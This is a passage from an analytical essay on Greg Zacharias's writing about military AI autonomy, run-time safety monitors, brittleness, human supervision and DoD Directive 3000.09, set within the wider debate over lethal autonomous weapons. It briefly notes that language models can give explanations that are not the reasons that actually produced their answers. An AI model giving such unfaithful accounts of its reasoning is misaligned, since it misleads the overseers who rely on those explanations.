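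For other dangers, the objection is sound. To check whether a truck is really a missile launcher, the monitor would have to tell trucks from launchers, which is the same problem the main program has to solve, and the same decoy might fool both. The system also needs a safe state to fall back on. An aircraft can climb away from a hill, but shutting down a missile defense system during an attack would leave people unprotected. An enemy who learned what triggers the monitor could set it off deliberately. And if every aircraft in a swarm has its own monitor, each may stay within its limits while the whole swarm searches the same valley and leaves the next one unsearched.

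Run-time checks therefore resolve the tension only where engineers can define the danger precisely and the system can escape it safely. In other cases, it would help to separate learning from use by retraining the system on new experience, then freezing and testing it before release. This gives testers a fixed version to examine, but an enemy may have changed tactics by the time that version arrives. It also gives up some of what Zacharias hoped for from experiential learning, though AlphaGo, his book's best-known example, did not need to learn during use. AlphaGo had learned from human games and from playing against itself, and its networks did not change during its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, although the book presents it as a machine that learns during use.

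### What has happened since

A later test used the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that software can fly. AI programs trained by machine learning began flying it in December 2022, and in September 2023 it flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA, which ran the program, said the safety pilots on board never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. Over 21 flights, the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

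The flights show that learned software can handle a fast, difficult task in a real aircraft, which is a harder test than a simulator. They are weaker evidence about brittleness, because the engineers knew the aircraft, the airspace and the kind of opponent in advance and revised the software between flights. A better test would expose a fixed version of the software to tactics, damage or jamming that its developers had not been told about, and compare its losses with those of human pilots facing the same surprises.

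Official guidance still supports much of Zacharias's diagnosis. The 2025 guidebook warns of unknown performance in untested scenarios, and describes systems that keep learning after deployment as "not yet widespread". But it advises testers and does not measure how far performance falls in unfamiliar conditions. Americans for Responsible Innovation go further than Zacharias did, arguing that the performance of machine-learning systems degrades unpredictably outside their training conditions and that neither the operator nor the system can reliably notice in time. Their paper does not test this claim either. The claim is plausible for a narrow image classifier, but how much accuracy a particular military system loses would have to be measured.

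Some of the book's descriptions of AI are out of date. Its chart of the three waves gives second-wave systems "minimal reasoning ability" and no grasp of context. Large language models, which also learn statistically from data, now reason through long problems, use context, pick up new tasks from a few examples and converse with people. The authors expected these abilities from the third wave, which some researchers thought would combine statistical learning with the older logical methods. The authors also predicted that adding more layers of the same type to a network would not make it cognitively flexible. Language models consist largely of one type of layer repeated many times, yet they can switch between writing a program, doing algebra and arguing in words. They can also explain their answers, although the stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the answers.

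These models are less brittle than the systems Zacharias described, but their envelope is harder to define because nobody designed them for a fixed list of conditions that a tester could check. US forces have already used one, Anthropic's Claude, within the Maven Smart System during operations against Iran, according to press reports cited by Americans for Responsible Innovation. The military would have to define such a model's envelope itself, task by task, through tests under conditions like those in which it plans to use the model.

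## Which decisions does he leave to people, and how does that fit US policy on autonomous weapons?

Even if a machine passes its tests for a task, someone must decide whether it should have that task. At the 2015 House hearing, Zacharias said that Air Force engineers would keep airmen at the center of a system's design, and that in operations airmen would stay "at the center of the critical decisions". He did not specify which decisions were critical, or explain whether being at the center of one meant making it, approving it or watching a machine make it.

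### His answer on lethal force

James Langevin, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, asked in his opening statement whether some lethal capabilities should keep a human in the loop or become autonomous, like the close-range systems that defend ships. He later asked how the services would handle the chain of command as systems, particularly lethal ones, became more autonomous.

Zacharias replied that this was "a little out of my scope", because he worked on science and technology, but he thought much of the answer lay in trust and proficiency. A system should perform well within its limits, and either it or its operator should detect when it is exceeding them. People and machines should understand their shared goals and train together, and the machine should be able to explain itself. He also wanted the Air Force to develop its operating concepts alongside the technology, instead of having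 finished machines handed over without them.

These are sensible conditions for giving a machine more to do, but they don't establish who is accountable for a wrongful death. The Navy's witness, Frank Kelley, said more directly that a commander would be accountable, and that designers had to work out what information the commander would need to exercise judgment. Zacharias did not say this, though his answer is compatible with it.

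In a written question, the chairman asked Zacharias what policy challenges he expected from a planned strike drone cheap enough that the Air Force could afford to lose it. Zacharias listed purchasing, training, maintenance, storage and airworthiness, but not the choice of targets. The omission suggests that he saw himself as a technical adviser and left the rules on force to others, though it doesn't show that he would have let the drone choose its targets.

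Zacharias and colleagues come closer to the subject in an imagined attack on an enemy's air defenses. Autonomous systems fly with the strike aircraft, report new threats, and "propose (and manage)" electronic, cyber and physical attacks on the radars that support long-range missiles. The scenario does not specify whether a person approves each attack. The word "propose" suggests that someone does, but "manage" could mean that the machine continues by itself.

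### The exception for cyber defense

Zacharias was clearest about cases in which people are too slow. His main example was cyber defense, where a response may have to come within a millisecond. In written answers to Congress, he explained that even a quick human reaction to a simple signal takes about 250 times as long, and that cyber operators have to make complex decisions from masses of data. He favored having people supervise these systems at first, then having them run without an operator.

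For some evidence that machines could do the work, he pointed to DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest for automated systems that find flaws in software, prove they are real, and repair them. At the 24-hour qualifying event in June 2015, the systems dealt with almost all the vulnerable programs, made most of the repairs within the first two hours, and found some flaws that the programmers had not known about.

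Competing in a contest is easier than defending a working network, where a hasty repair could shut down something a unit needs. Zacharias acknowledged that the Air Force still had to find out how much confidence such systems deserved and what legal and policy obstacles they faced. The case for speed also doesn't automatically apply to weapons, because nobody can undo a missile strike, while an operator can often restore a connection that a machine wrongly blocked.

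In the same answer, he described research on machine learning for command and control. The software would recommend how to plan missions, which targets to choose and which weapons to use against them, but a person would still decide, at least formally.

### When human control is only nominal

A person can have full authority over a machine and still have little influence on what it does, partly because people lose situation awareness when they only watch a machine work. Zacharias and colleagues therefore sometimes want the person to take an active part in the task. People who do more of the task are better at judging whether the machine is right.

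Automation does not necessarily free people to pay attention, either. The older studies listed in Zacharias's 2016 slides suggest that automation helps least when workload is highest, and that people find monitoring demanding. In one, pilots reported the same or higher workload with automation during critical phases of flight. A supervisor who appears to have little to do may therefore be tired by the time something goes wrong.

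Decision aids can also weaken human control. According to the slides, people benefit from machines that gather and combine information or carry out tasks, but machines that simply generate options can make people perform worse. The book suggests two reasons. When advice comes without its reasoning or an estimate of its uncertainty, people take longer to evaluate it and often decide no more accurately. They are also likely to consider only the options the machine lists.

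Suppose a planning aid offers a commander three ways to destroy a bridge. The commander compares them carefully and approves the best, but never asks whether blocking the road would be enough. The commander has then left the more important decision, whether to destroy the bridge at all, to the machine.

This evidence shows why requiring a person to approve each attack may achieve little if that person lacks the time, information or alternatives to refuse. Much of it comes from aviation and older automation, however, so it does not measure how often officers would accept bad advice about targets.

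The authors considered the distinction between in the loop and on the loop "less useful" for teams of people and machines. They wanted operators to be able to choose, for each task, anything from no machine help to complete machine responsibility. That flexibility makes sense for flying a surveillance route, but for lethal force someone would also have to limit how much an operator could hand over to the machine, since an overloaded crew might hand over everything.

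### Can machines supervise while airmen stay at the center?

A harder problem is that the book calls for machines that can change roles, sometimes supervise, and help negotiate those changes. Elsewhere, Zacharias and colleagues criticize the Air Force's vision for 2035, in which human battle managers control large numbers of self-coordinating vehicles. They call this "probably upside down" and want machines to be "central participants" in managing the battle. Less than four years earlier, Zacharias had told Congress that airmen would be at the center of critical decisions.

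The two positions can fit together. Auto GCAS overrides a pilot for a few seconds for one narrow purpose, and the pilot can switch it off beforehand. Similarly, a machine could assign aircraft to tasks while a commander sets the goals and prohibitions and can stop the operation. A central participant also doesn't have to be in charge.

The fit with US policy becomes doubtful as the machine's role grows. Suppose the machine matches 60 aircraft to 60 targets and the commander has five minutes to approve the plan, which leaves five seconds per target. The commander is in the loop for every attack but can't meaningfully judge any of them. To keep airmen at the center, the Air Force would have to give the commander more time or fewer decisions, or limit the machine to choices that the commander's instructions had largely settled. Neither passage sets such a limit.

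### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first version of Directive 3000.09, already set policy on these questions when Zacharias testified and when his book appeared. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced it.

Under the 2023 version, a weapon that can select and engage targets by itself counts as autonomous even if a supervisor can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, but it may find and rank possible targets, time the shot and steer itself.

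For example, an officer who picks out a column of six tanks and launches a missile that homes in on it is using a semi-autonomous weapon. If the officer instead sends a missile to destroy any tank of a certain model within a ten-kilometer square, the weapon is autonomous, because a model of tank is not a "specific target group".

Zacharias's working definition of autonomy differs from the directive's. A missile that finds its own way around unexpected defenses to reach the chosen column could be autonomous by his definition but only semi-autonomous under the directive. A simple weapon that dives at any radar of a listed type is autonomous under the directive, though it may be too inflexible to meet Zacharias's definition.

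Both versions of the policy require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither requires a person in the loop, and the 2023 glossary does not define the phrase. A commander may therefore exercise judgment before launch, by choosing the weapon, the area and the time.

The directive also requires developers to test weapons under realistic conditions against adaptive enemies and to look for unanticipated emergent behavior. A weapon that cannot complete an attack as its commander intended must break off the attack or request more input. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status, and switch its functions on and off.

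Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. Some supervised weapons that defend bases, ships, aircraft or vehicles are also exempt, as are weapons that use only nonlethal, nonphysical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The 2023 revision kept this structure but changed several rules.

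| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of testing and training | To "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated | To provide "sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, geographic area and other relevant constraints |
| Supervised defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Those defending crewed bases and platforms, if they do not select people as targets | Also those defending uncrewed vehicles; "materiel" targets only |
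| Loss of communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not select new targets by themselves | No separate rule |
| Waiver for urgent military need | Cannot cover the legal review | No stated exception for the legal review |
| AI | No specific rules | Must follow the Pentagon's AI ethical principles |

Two of these changes are less permissive than they look. A weapon designed to select new targets after losing contact would have an autonomous mode, so it would need senior review unless another exemption applied. The waiver covers the senior review requirements, but the military services must still conduct legal reviews under a separate paragraph.

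### How his views compare with the directive

In their chapter on trust, Zacharias and colleagues describe the directive as "broad guidance". Just before that, they show public concern by listing articles whose headlines they call controversial, including "The Case for Banning Killer Robots", but they neither support nor rebut a ban. In their introduction, they mention that a Harvard study had recommended treaty restrictions among other ways to manage catastrophic risks, and they describe their own goal as much narrower.

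Zacharias later worked in the Pentagon's operational testing office, which the 2012 version of the policy made responsible for standards of realistic testing. This connection doesn't show what he thought of the directive, and any closer agreement or disagreement with it is an inference from his general views.

The directive's rules on training, feedback and understandable controls closely resemble his advice on calibrated trust. But he also wanted machines to monitor their own limits and estimate their confidence. The rule that a weapon must break off or request help only partly achieves this, because the weapon must first detect that something is wrong, and a missile that mistakes a bus for a rocket launcher with high confidence would not detect its error.

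The 2023 version addresses brittleness by requiring a new senior review if a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. This works best for changes that the Pentagon plans, but an enemy can introduce a new decoy overnight. The directive therefore also requires monitoring after fielding and software that developers can reprogram quickly. Zacharias's doubts about exhaustive testing suggest that some failures would still first appear in combat. His doubts also make "sufficient confidence" a more realistic promise than the 2012 version's "ensure".

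The greatest tension between Zacharias's material and the directive concerns human judgment. The directive exempts some defensive weapons from senior review partly because an operator supervises them, but his material on situation awareness shows how weak supervision can be. If a ship's radar detects 20 missiles 24 kilometers away, approaching at 300 meters per second, the supervisor has 80 seconds before they arrive, or four seconds for each. The supervisor could shut down the defenses in that time but could hardly check every target.

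Besides relying on the supervisor, the directive limits the exemption to local defense against materiel targets. This reduces the danger to people but doesn't remove it, because an aircraft is materiel and may have a crew. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American one.

Cyber defense, where Zacharias makes his strongest case for removing the operator, raises no such conflict because neither version of the policy covers cyberspace capabilities. For the same reason, the policy doesn't support his case.

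### The dispute over lethal autonomous weapons

In *Losing Humanity*, published two days before the 2012 directive, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch also criticized the 2023 revision for the vagueness of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and for the waiver. It and many governments want a treaty that requires meaningful human control.

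The objection to vagueness is sound, because the phrase alone does not settle disagreements about what is appropriate. One commander might think it appropriate to choose an area and let a weapon search for targets there for an hour, while another might insist on approving each target.

Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, and Michael Horowitz, who later oversaw its revision, have defended a more flexible approach. In a 2015 primer on meaningful human control, they proposed that operators should make informed, conscious decisions and have enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful. They also proposed that the weapon should be well tested and its operators properly trained. Under these standards, a person would not have to approve every shot, a requirement that would make some missile defenses useless.

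Their conditions are close to what Zacharias told Langevin, but a commander could meet all of them at launch and still lose control of the result. The commander may know who is on a road that a weapon searches for two minutes, but a convoy of refugees may arrive while it searches a district for six hours. The 2023 directive addresses this danger by limiting time and area, but it sets no maximum for either. "Meaningful" is no more precise than "appropriate", so a treaty would also need specific rules, such as a ban on weapons that select people as targets.

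Others argue that human decisions now limit how fast militaries can act. In *On Hyperwar* (2017), the retired US general John Allen and the technology executive Amir Husain foresaw wars in which machines make almost all combat decisions. Their argument is strong when missiles are incoming, but weaker when the target is a building that analysts have watched for a week. Jamming creates a different pressure towards autonomy, because it can cut the link between a drone and its pilot. In Ukraine, some drones can finish an attack after losing contact. Such a weapon would count as semi-autonomous under the directive if the pilot had already selected the target, so this use does not by itself justify letting machines choose whom to attack.

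Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where a single state can block an agreement because decisions require consensus. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations. The convention's expert group was due to report to a review conference in November 2026, and no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is yet in force.

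The dispute has also reached the Pentagon's suppliers. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Anthropic argued partly that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, an argument Zacharias would have recognized.
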